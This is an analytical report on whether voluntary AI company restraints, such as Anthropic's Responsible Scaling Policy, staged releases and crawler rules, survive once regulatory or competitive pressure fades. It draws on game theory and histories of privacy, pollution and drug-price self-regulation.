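# Whether voluntary AI practices survive when legal or competitive pressure disappears

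## What a voluntary practice is, and how to tell whether it survived

AI companies restrain themselves in many ways that no law requires. They keep their web crawlers off pages whose owners object, give a new model to a few users before everyone else, turn away some customers, and publish policies on how much danger they will accept. Most of these restraints lose the company data, time or sales. Companies usually accept these losses because of something outside the company, such as a regulator who might step in, a possible lawsuit, customers who care, or rivals who accept the same limits. A court ruling, an election or a competitor's product launch can take that reason away, and this report is about what happens to the restraint afterwards.

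A recent case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a voluntary practice has survived. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reasoned that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced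 that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's policy, read alone, suggests that the restraint ended in February, while the November announcement of a delay suggests that it survived. But outside pressure returned between the two. In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The November delay is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic does when nobody is pushing it towards caution.

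### Voluntary practices, outside incentives and removals

A voluntary practice is a restraint that a company adopts although no law in force requires it. A bill before a legislature puts pressure on companies but does not yet bind them. A promise is still voluntary if a government asks for it or organises it. In September 2026 six AI developers signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball described it as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the pledges are still voluntary, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

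This definition is broad, and environmental policy researchers adopted a similar one long ago. An OECD report on European industry listed eleven names for such arrangements, including "covenants", "voluntary codes" and "co-regulation", and covered all of them.

A practice can stop being voluntary without the company changing what it does. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy, it noted that California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes a framework under those rules is complying with the law, so the framework is evidence about voluntary restraint only where it promises more than the law requires.

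An outside incentive is anything outside a company that gives it a reason to keep a restraint. It can come from the threat of regulation or lawsuits, customers, rivals who do the same, public attention, or job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Amodei writes that those companies almost always then took much more interest in the practice. Managers may also keep a restraint because they believe in it. If it outlasts its outside incentives, that is a sign that they do, although it may only mean that nobody has got round to changing it.

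A removal is a datable event that weakens or ends an outside incentive. For example, in December 2025 the US district judge Sidney Stein dismissed one of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The claim concerned robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from all or part of the site. Ziff Davis argued that the file was a technical barrier that OpenAI had illegally circumvented. Stein held that the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access*, 2025), and he called its instructions "merely requests" (Eric Goldman's blog, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). He also refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim because the amendment "would be futile" (order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge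 Stein on robots.txt*, 2025).

Pressure rarely disappears completely. Stein let other copyright claims against OpenAI go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises a separate case in which a federal court allowed most of Reddit's circumvention claims against a scraping company and the AI search firm Perplexity. The alleged barrier in that case was an access-control system run by Google. A company that ignores robots.txt now faces less legal risk in the United States than it did before Stein's ruling, but some risk remains.

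Some incentives also fade without any event that can be dated. Anthropic gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for its February rewrite. That climate may well have influenced the company, but its effect is much harder to test than that of a judge's order because nobody can say on which day the climate changed.

### Two directions of pressure

Much confusion about voluntary restraint comes from using "pressure" for two opposite forces. Regulators, customers and rivals with matching rules encourage restraint, while a race to release discourages it. If "competitive pressure" means the race, its disappearance should make restraint easier and is no cause for worry. Restraint is at risk when the supporting pressure disappears, or when the opposing pressure grows until it outweighs the support.

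Rivals can make it easier or harder for a company to keep holding back a model. While they hold back their own models, the company loses little by doing the same. Once one of them releases, the company that still waits loses customers, and its waiting protects the public less because a similar capability is already available. Amodei's essay describes a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial competition, and a "Race to the Top" that works against it as companies copy practices that attract staff and customers.

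How to restore a lapsed restraint depends on why the company dropped it. If a regulator lost interest, renewed attention to that one company might be enough. But if the company was trying to keep up with rivals, only something that binds the rivals too is likely to help.

Companies' own explanations tend to mix the causes. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited the political climate, safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone, and tests that could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The testing problem has nothing to do with pressure in either direction. All three reasons may be true, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcement how much each one mattered.

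### Text, conduct and the four outcomes

A restraint can persist in text, meaning that the company's published rule still contains it, or in conduct, meaning that the company still behaves as the restraint requires, whatever its documents contain. It can also persist in both. Researchers have long studied the gap between companies' written commitments and their behaviour. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked when a "symbolic" commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This finding does not show what happens after regulators stop watching, but it gives good reason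 to measure text and conduct separately.

With replacement added, there are four ways for a practice to survive in some form:

- It persists in text and conduct. Anthropic switched on filters against help with chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and, by its own account, kept them through the 2026 rewrite.
- It persists in text only. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges dating from 2023 and gave credit for reporting safety evaluations to just five.
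- It persists in conduct only. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and stated that the decision "does not stem from" its written policy.
- A replacement takes over. In place of its old hard commitments, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

These examples are all imperfect. A low score on the White House pledges may reflect a company's lack of disclosure as much as a lack of action. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the old pause promise mainly addressed other dangers, so the company's conduct only loosely matches the promise.

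Replacement is the outcome most open to dispute, because it depends on a judgment that the new safeguard serves a similar purpose. One way to judge is to ask what the old restraint could have stopped. As written, the pause promise could have stopped a training run. The new policy requires regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, which make a dangerous decision more visible but don't forbid it. The reports replace the disclosure in the old policy, but they are a weak replacement for the pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took a harsher view in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and urged Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back".

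A practice has lapsed if it ends and nothing comparable replaces it. If the company announces the lapse, outsiders at least know they can no longer rely on the practice. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic showed more integrity by officially breaking its commitments than it would have by silently breaking them later. The worst case is arguably when a company changes its conduct but leaves the text of its commitment in place, because customers and regulators continue to rely on it.

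### What a fair test needs

To show that removing an incentive changed a practice, an investigator needs the date the incentive was removed, measurements of the practice before and after that date, and a comparison case in which the incentive stayed in place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawler fetched forbidden pages on 5% of its visits to American sites before a court ruling and on 15% afterwards. The ruling seems to account for ten percentage points. Now suppose that on sites in a country where the ruling has no force, the rate rose from 5% to 12% over the same months. Seven of the ten points then probably came from something else, and the estimate for the ruling is

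(15 − 5) − (12 − 5) = 3 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the ruling. It also fails if the ruling changes behaviour in both places, which could easily happen if a company runs one crawler with the same instructions worldwide.

Researchers need to choose the comparison carefully, because companies that volunteer for restraint may differ from those that do not. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that industrial facilities which committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this improvement only among facilities with clean records, so the average would have been a poor forecast for habitual offenders.

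Survival is also hard to measure. Even written policies change: Anthropic's list of policy versions runs from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July, so "the policy" means little without a version number. Conduct is harder to measure than text. ABC News reported the November delay as a delay to training, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, said the six weeks applied to the model's public release and to limits on its use by staff. An investigator who counts delays has to decide which of these to count. If broken promises make news more often than kept ones, they will also be overrepresented in the available cases.

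Companies often act before an expected ruling or rule arrives. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A researcher who compared their practices just before and after the deadline would find little change and might wrongly conclude that the law had no effect. Similarly, a company that expects to win a lawsuit can relax its practices before the ruling.

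A company's technology can change at the same time as its incentives. Anthropic published its rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, and the same day it gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. When the company withheld the model from general release in April, both the policy and the danger were new, so comparing its conduct before and after February can't separate the effects of the two changes.

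A restraint that costs nothing will survive the removal of any legal or competitive pressure, so its survival is no evidence of commitment. Anthropic wrote that it could run its weapons filters alone "at reasonable costs", which makes their survival weaker evidence. The cost of the November delay is harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, a rise that Nolan (2026) linked to the news in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks cannot show that the delay was profitable, but it makes the delay hard to treat as purely a sacrifice.

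### The kinds of restraint

Crawler rules are the oldest restraint in the group and the easiest for outsiders to observe. A crawler downloads pages in bulk, often to build training data, and its operator decides whether to obey robots.txt. A user-triggered fetcher loads a page because a person asked an AI assistant a question, so robots.txt, which was written for crawlers, doesn't clearly apply to it.

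Data opt-outs are requests from rights-holders or users not to train AI on their data. Crawler logs can show whether a company collected a page, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the company trained on the contents.

Staged release means giving a model to a few users first, or releasing weaker versions first, and widening access later. Mythos Preview, for example, went to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. A rival's release of a comparable model is the event most likely to undo such a restraint.

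Use restrictions are refusals to sell to certain customers or to allow certain uses. The best-known are bans on military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026. Some narrower limits remained, including those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's, are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. A company with such a clause can weaken its safeguards under competitive pressure and still be following its policy.

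Promises to governments, such as the White House pledges of 2023 and the accord of 2026, differ from other voluntary practices because the government both receives the promise and provides much of the incentive to keep it. After a change of government, a promise can therefore remain signed even though the officials who asked for it have left.

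## Why a company would keep a restraint that nothing enforces

A company may have several reasons to keep a restraint that costs money and that no law requires. It may be trying to keep the government from writing a law. It may keep the restraint because its rivals do, and because they would drop it if the company did. Or its people may have come to value the practice, whatever first led the company to adopt it. Most real cases probably involve a mix of these motives, but each implies a different outcome when an outside incentive disappears.

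### Heading off regulation

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models voluntary restraint as a way for companies to discourage citizens from organising for stricter rules. Citizens who want a stricter rule have to learn about the problem, find one another and lobby, and they can't recover that effort if they lose. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and citizens then decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. Otherwise, the voluntary level stands.

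A made-up example shows how the companies can profit from moving first. A binding rule would be worth 50 to the public, and organising to get it costs 20. Without voluntary restraint, the public organises and comes out 30 ahead. If the companies first volunteer restraint worth slightly more than 30, the binding rule would add slightly less than 20, so organising is no longer worthwhile. The companies have avoided a rule worth 50 by conceding a little over 30. If organising later becomes harder and costs 40, a concession of just over 10 is enough. The model therefore predicts that restraint shrinks as the public's political strength does and vanishes only when organising costs more than the rule is worth.

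Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence in releases of toxic chemicals. They couldn't observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy, and found that firms cut their releases as membership grew. The proxy is imperfect because conservation-minded residents are also customers and employees, who can pressure a plant without going through a legislature. The test also covers only a rising threat, so it doesn't establish that firms release more when the threat falls.

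For a single company the decision comes down to a simple condition. Restraint pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of regulation without the restraint, p₁ the chance with it, L what regulation would cost the company and C what the restraint costs. As an illustration, let the restraint cost 10 and regulation 100. If restraint cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, it gains the company 0.20 × 100 = 20, and the company keeps it. Once the threat has faded, the same restraint might cut the risk only from 5% to 2%. It then gains 3, and the company drops it.

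C should include only costs that the company can still avoid. If the company has already spent 8 of the 10 on equipment or software, continuing costs just 2, and the restraint survives even the faded threat. This account therefore predicts that restraints with recurring costs, such as forgone sales, will lapse well before those that a company pays for once.

Even a high risk of regulation gives a company reason to keep a voluntary restraint only if the restraint lowers that risk. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, separates threats that a firm's behaviour can influence from those it can't. A company might therefore abandon a voluntary practice either because a law has become unlikely or because legislators will pass one whatever the industry does.

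Stango's own case began on 11 November 1991, when President George H. W. Bush remarked that he would like to see lower credit card rates. One business day later the US Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. The House never passed the cap, and the threat had mostly gone by late April 1992, but several large issuers cut their rates in the meantime. Shares in the companies that announced cuts during the threat rose by more than 10% on average, after adjusting for the market, and their rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. Cuts announced at other times had no such effect. Only three announcements fell clearly within the threat period, so these figures are rough, but investors seem to have believed that one issuer's cut protected the whole industry.

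That benefit to rivals is the most serious problem for the pre-emption account. If everyone gains when one company holds back, each company would rather another did it. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) describes this problem in the drug industry in the early 1990s. Merck pledged in 1990 to keep its price rises at or below inflation, and no other major drugmaker joined it. By March 1993, with a White House task force working on health care reform, nine companies had made the pledge. Their trade association then asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that it could audit the pledges and deal with firms that broke them. The department refused in October 1993, but the industry had apparently coordinated without permission. Of the 162 list prices in the study that changed in the six months before the refusal, 82 changed by almost exactly 4.2%. Companies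 that sold more drugs to the elderly, and so had more to fear from reform, were somewhat more likely to choose that figure.

Congress shelved the reform in September 1994. About two years later, The Pharma Letter's *US Drug Price Restraint* reported that many drugmakers had raised prices well above inflation despite their pledges, and quoted the head of a pharmacy chain who blamed Washington's loss of interest. Retail pharmacists were suing manufacturers over discounts at the time, so they were not neutral. But Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies later raised prices faster. Both may be right. A company that limits a price rise to 3% for one year and then returns to its usual 6% has ended its restraint, but its customers keep paying less than they otherwise would have unless it makes up the difference with larger increases later.

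Credit card rates kept falling after the threat had passed, by well over two percentage points within three years. Stango considers hard price competition from AT&T and other large newcomers a more plausible reason for the later decline. If so, a new outside incentive had replaced the old one, and the decline doesn't show that the restraint outlasted its cause.

Some pledges also lapse while the threat remains. In July 2018 Novartis promised to freeze its US prices for the rest of the year, and four other drugmakers made similar announcements after criticism from President Trump, according to KFF Health News' *Déjà Voodoo*. By late December companies were planning new price changes, even though, as The Washington Times (2018) reported, leaders of both parties had just put drug prices on the agenda for 2019. A company that only wants to wait out bad publicity can promise something brief and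 inexpensive. Merck's offer that summer included 10% cuts on drugs that made up less than 0.1% of its sales.

Weak voluntary commitments can help an industry avoid regulation. Malhotra (2019) describes experiments in which activists, officials and ordinary citizens gave their views on strict environmental rules before and after learning what companies would do voluntarily. In simulations based on the work, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted demanding standards and to 16% when it adopted weak ones. If the public responds mainly to how many companies sign, an industry can avoid regulation with a pledge that hardly constrains anyone, and the pledge's survival would be little evidence of real restraint.

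Some companies volunteer restraint to encourage a law that would benefit them. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine Regulation, Lyon recounts how DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont led in developing substitutes, and its promise helped persuade governments that a ban was affordable. When they agreed on one in 1990, DuPont gained more than any of its competitors. A company with this motive, like one trying to pre-empt a law, loses its reason for restraint when a law becomes unlikely. But it will welcome a law that the other would fight, so a company's lobbying can reveal which motive it has.

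Customers and activists can also keep pressuring companies after officials stop. In the model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, companies that face no active regulator still restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts. A change of government therefore fully removes the pressure on a company only if a boycott is unlikely.

### Matching rivals

Suppose two AI companies each have a new model and must choose between releasing it now and waiting for more testing. Game theorists write T for the payoff to a company that releases while the other waits, R for each company's payoff if both wait, P for each company's payoff if both release, and S for the payoff to a company that waits while the other releases. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In a single round, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get P, although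 both would have preferred R.

When companies face the same choice repeatedly, a company may hold back because releasing today could hurt it later. Axelrod (2000) calls this the "shadow of the future". The simplest strategy that uses it is the grim trigger, in which each company waits until any company releases, then releases in every later round (Game Theory 101, *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

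Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company puts on the next round relative to this one. It is low if the company is impatient or expects the game to end soon. Against a grim-trigger rival, the two options are worth

waiting for good: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

releasing now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Waiting is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

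δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A company with δ = 0.6 values waiting at 7.5 and releasing at 6.5, so it waits. If the market grows until T, the prize for releasing first, is 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the same company releases, even though no regulator, judge or rival has done anything.

A new entrant that ignores the understanding does more damage. If it takes the customers whom the other two were forgoing, R might fall from 3 to 0.5, less than the companies would get if they all released. The threshold becomes 4.5/4, which is above 1, so no amount of patience can meet it. The incumbents could save the restraint only by bringing the newcomer into the understanding or by getting a law that binds it.

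Secrecy weakens the restraint too. Suppose that a company which cheats has only a probability q of being caught in each round, and goes on collecting T until then. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P))

With the original payoffs and a one-in-four chance of detection, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A public release can't be hidden, so rivals can respond to it. They can't easily see what data a competitor trained on or how thoroughly it tested a model, so the theory gives much less reason to expect mutual restraint in those areas.

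Restraint also depends on the game having no known last round. In a known last round, both companies release because neither can be punished later. Since holding back in the round before can't prevent that, both release then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI company that expects one breakthrough to settle the industry's future may see the next launch as something close to a last round.

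People follow this logic only loosely. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had volunteers play against robots they knew were using the grim trigger, and varied the chance that the game would continue. First-round cooperation rose with that chance, as the theory predicts, but was higher overall than it predicts. Some players cooperated and then defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end. Companies, unlike these volunteers, have to guess at each other's strategies.

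A fair criticism of the repeated-game account is that it permits too many outcomes. When δ is above the threshold, mutual waiting is stable, but so is everyone always releasing. The condition can be used to identify restraints that can't last, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the others will. Matching behaviour doesn't prove the account either, because companies under the same outside threat will also move together. In 1993, for example, drugmakers all held prices down because they faced a threat from the White House.

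### When rivals supply a substitute

A rival's release can end a restraint even at a company that doesn't care about retaliation or market share, because withholding a product prevents only harm that wouldn't happen anyway. Suppose a company expects its model to cause harm that it values at 40, and waiting costs it 15 in lost sales, so it waits. Then a competitor releases a model, and three-quarters of the people who would have misused the first model can use that one instead. Waiting now prevents harm of only 10, which is less than the 15 in lost sales, so even a perfectly conscientious company would release. Anthropic's 2026 argument against making promises that bind it alone draws partly on this reasoning.

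A company can validly argue that withholding a model prevents less harm once a rival has released a substitute, but this argument is easy to abuse. The company that wants to release also judges how good the substitute is, and it benefits from overrating it. A second supplier usually adds something, even if only lower prices or wider access, so withholding the model usually still prevents some harm. If every company reasons this way, each can point to the one before it, and the least careful developer in effect sets the release date for all of them. An outsider can check part of the claim by comparing the two models on the dangerous ability. If the rival's model is far weaker, the substitute argument can't explain the release.

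The benefit of some restraints depends little on what other companies do. A company that honours a user's request not to train on their conversations protects that user from its own training, even if other companies ignore such requests. Similarly, a crawler that stays off a small website spares the server its traffic, even if other crawlers visit. If companies drop such restraints as soon as a competitor does, the reason is probably what they lose by keeping them, because the benefit hasn't changed.

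### When the practice becomes part of the company

Sociologists use the term institutionalisation for one way a practice can outlive its original purpose. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) quotes the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1957 definition: to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand".

A company might start testing its models for dangerous abilities because it fears a law. It hires a testing team, which writes procedures, and adds the team's approval to its launch checklist. A few years later the legal threat is gone, but a manager who wants to skip the tests has to overrule colleagues, rewrite the checklist and explain the change to staff who joined partly because they had heard that the company takes testing seriously. Part of the deterrent is financial, since staff who quit are expensive to replace. But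 if testing has become institutionalised in Selznick's sense, the managers keep doing it because they think it's worthwhile, and may never calculate whether it pays.

If an observer calls a practice institutionalised because it lasted, institutionalisation can't then explain why it lasted. Zucker (1987) criticised earlier theories as tautological for a similar reason, and gave two signs to look for instead: people treat the practice as a rule that exists independently of them, and the organisation has built it into formal structures that don't depend on particular individuals. At an AI company, an investigator could check before the pressure disappears whether a safety team has its own budget and the authority to stop a launch, and whether the practice has already survived the departure of the executive who championed it.

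Even a well-established rule may not determine what staff do. Meyer and Rowan, who describe institutionalised practices as having "a rulelike status in social thought and action", distinguish an organisation's formal structure from what its technical staff do. A company can keep its review board and published policy for years while engineers bypass both. Short and Toffel found that facilities kept their commitments better under close regulatory scrutiny, which is another reason not to rely on internal culture alone.

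Executives can also abandon a restraint without abandoning the values behind it. Those who sincerely care about safety may give up a restraint that holds their company back because they decide the world is safer with the company at the frontier. Anyone relying on the restraint then loses its protection, even though the executives are still committed to safety.

### Telling the explanations apart

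The most informative cases are those in which only one incentive disappears. For example, an election can weaken the threat of regulation while rivals are still holding back, or a rival can release a model while legislators are still paying attention.

| Why the company holds back | Regulatory threat fades, rivals still hold back | A rival releases, regulatory threat remains |
|---|---|---|
| To head off regulation | Restraint weakens, starting with the parts that cost most to continue | Restraint continues if it still lowers the chance of a law |
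| To match rivals | Restraint continues | Restraint ends soon, even if the rival's model is weaker |
| To prevent harm that nobody else would cause | Restraint continues | Restraint ends only if the rival's model is comparable |
| Because staff and managers value it | Restraint continues | Restraint continues, or ends after an internal fight |

The best evidence that a company has institutionalised a restraint is that it keeps the restraint after both legal and competitive pressure disappear, provided that the restraint still requires it to give something up and no new incentive has replaced the old ones.

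Investigators can also compare what a company does in public with what it does in private. A company that wants to reassure legislators has most reason to restrain itself where they can see it. Ellison and Wolfram had data on the list prices of drugs, which were public, and on the prices wholesale buyers paid for antibiotics, which mostly were not. The clustering of price changes in 1993 was striking in the list prices and much weaker in the prices paid. They could not rule out that the companies had tried to hold down both and found the second harder, but the pattern is what one would expect if the industry was acting to reassure legislators. If managers at an AI company value a restraint for its own sake, they should apply it just as strictly to internal models and private contracts as to products that reporters can test.

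## What happened to self-regulation in online privacy, pollution control and gene synthesis

Most AI companies' voluntary restraints are only a few years old, too recent to show how well they last. American internet companies began promising to protect privacy in the late 1990s, and regulators have since lost interest in the subject and regained it. For air pollution, there is a statistical comparison of factories that kept their commitments with factories that didn't. Makers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily screened their orders since 2009, so their screening may be an example of a restraint that lasted.

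### Privacy programmes and the attention of one regulator

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, held a workshop on companies that track people across websites to choose which adverts to show them. Twelve of these companies responded by forming the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), and in 2000 they issued 21 pages of standards drafted with the FTC's support. The main protection was an opt-out cookie, a small file in a person's browser signalling that members should not target them. Clearing the browser's cookies also deleted the opt-out.

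In 2000 the FTC told Congress that voluntary privacy programmes fell well short of what it wanted, but the pressure eased in October 2001, when its new chairman, Timothy Muris, decided against asking for a general online privacy law. Gellman and Dixon (2011) report in *Many Failures* that the NAI had two members left by 2002 and stayed at two for about two years. TRUSTe, which handled complaints against members, published less about those complaints over the years and ended its separate reports in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone ever carried out the audits the standards required. After the FTC scheduled a new meeting on targeted advertising for 2007, several companies joined the NAI or announced that they would. In 2008 the NAI proposed new standards and asked for public comment, which it had never done with the old ones.

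The NAI shrank when the FTC lost interest and grew when that interest returned, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance than a single decline would be. The main rival explanation is the dot-com crash, which ruined many advertising companies in the same years that the FTC lost interest. The market had recovered by 2007, which could also explain the NAI's later growth. The crash can explain why there were fewer companies to join, but not why most of the survivors stayed out or why the audits lapsed.

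The Individual Reference Services Group, which began in 1997, also dissolved itself, in September 2001. Its members, including Equifax and LexisNexis, sold information that identifies or locates people. They had agreed to limit who could buy the non-public information and to undergo yearly reviews, and the FTC had recommended giving the group a chance. Its law firm said the reason for dissolving was that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, now regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, because the Act covered financial institutions and was almost two years old by then. They cite reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened and had tired of paying for the group.

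That verdict seems too harsh. Rules under the Act also restricted what credit bureaus could pass on from banks' records, and the group had fought those rules in court and lost earlier in 2001, in *Individual Reference Services Group v. FTC*. So the law had replaced part of the group's promise. But the group's principles also covered non-public information from other sources, and its members offered no substitute for that protection.

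Two other groups existed mainly to promote self-regulation. In 2001, the Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included IBM and Ford, announced an advertising campaign worth at least $30 million. It handed over its work the following year. The Online Privacy Alliance started with more than 60 companies and associations in 1998 and did little after 2001. Its website was updated in 2011, when Congress and the FTC were interested in privacy again.

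BBBOnline, a programme run by the Better Business Bureau network, fits the pattern less well. Companies that wanted its privacy seal had to accept independent verification and a complaints procedure with published statistics. By 2000 it had licensed the seal to 244 companies. The programme continued for years after the FTC's interest had faded, and stopped taking applications in 2007, just as that interest was returning. If only fear of regulation had sustained it, it should have closed earlier or found new customers in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that it asked too much of companies, though they concede that the reasons are unclear. Some companies still cited the programme in their privacy policies after it had closed, when nobody was left to enforce its requirements.

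A lasting incentive doesn't guarantee good conduct either. From 2000, American companies could import personal data from Europe by declaring each year that they met the standards of the Safe Harbor Framework, which the US Commerce Department ran. The framework was still operating in 2011, and companies always had a reason to join because they needed the data. But hardly anyone checked whether they met the standards, and three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many participants didn't.

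Gellman and Dixon are not neutral. Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, the advocacy group that published their history, and they count any self-regulatory body that disappeared as a failure, whatever the reason. They also chose the leading programmes of the period and acknowledge that outsiders can hardly assess what trade associations did internally, so their history may omit less visible successes. Their dates and membership figures are more useful than their judgement that the programmes failed.

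The NAI describes its own history differently. Its annual report for 2025 celebrates 25 years of continuous operation and lists 74 member companies, more than 70 of which went through a privacy review. Both accounts can be true, because the organisation never closed but for a time its rules bound almost no companies. Its age is therefore a poor measure of how long companies restrained themselves. Its work has also changed. Twenty states now have general privacy laws in effect, and much of the review consists of checking whether members are ready for what state regulators expect. The NAI's current membership shows that companies will pay for help with the law, but it is much weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves without legal pressure.

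### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009 as a simpler alternative to opt-out cookies. Once a user had ticked a box, the browser sent a short signal with every page request to show that the user did not want to be tracked. Sites could ignore the signal, just as crawlers can ignore robots.txt. In 2010 the FTC's staff suggested that such a mechanism could come from legislation or from "robust, enforceable self-regulation". Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari supported Do Not Track by the spring of 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

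Sending the Do Not Track signal cost browser makers almost nothing. Honouring it would have cost advertising companies part of their income, and they had not agreed on what "tracking" meant. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, promised at a White House event to respect browser signals. That spring Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default was not a user's choice, and in October the alliance told its members that they could ignore signals sent by default. Honouring the signal had looked affordable when few people would turn it on, but it became expensive once a major browser was going to send it for all its users.

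The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to define the Do Not Track signal and what obeying it required. The alliance quit the group in 2013. The W3C said it would continue "with renewed momentum", but Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as the group's co-chair, was among those who doubted it would succeed. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because adoption had not progressed, according to its notice (Jia, 2019). Apple dropped the signal from Safari a month later (University of Oxford, *Do Not Track*, 2020). Firefox kept its checkbox until version 135. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, noted that many sites ignored the signal and typically had no legal duty to obey it (SC Media, *Mozilla retires ‘Do Not Track’ option from Firefox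 browser*).

Most websites never adopted Do Not Track, so it is not an example of a restraint that lapsed when pressure disappeared. Only the browsers kept up their part, offering the setting for more than a decade, and they gave up nothing by doing so. Counting the browsers that offered it would have made the scheme look successful.

Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* direct users to a replacement for Do Not Track built on Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells a website not to sell or share the user's data. Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed Global Privacy Control with Mozilla, *The New York Times* and others, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). The two signals are technically almost the same, each a one-character value sent with every request, but the newer one has legal backing.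 California requires businesses to honour such signals, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case over ignoring them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, credits this enforceability for the newer signal's success where Do Not Track failed. Colorado and several other states have adopted similar rules. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) explains that every browser must offer Californians an opt-out signal of this kind by January 2027.

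Websites have responded slowly. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found 2,429 sites in November 2022 with a link for opting out of data sales, as California law then required. Only 212 of them, about 9%, also respected Global Privacy Control. A year later 814 sites respected it, although that count may cover a wider group. Over the same year some sites removed their opt-out links, and most of those sites did not replace them.

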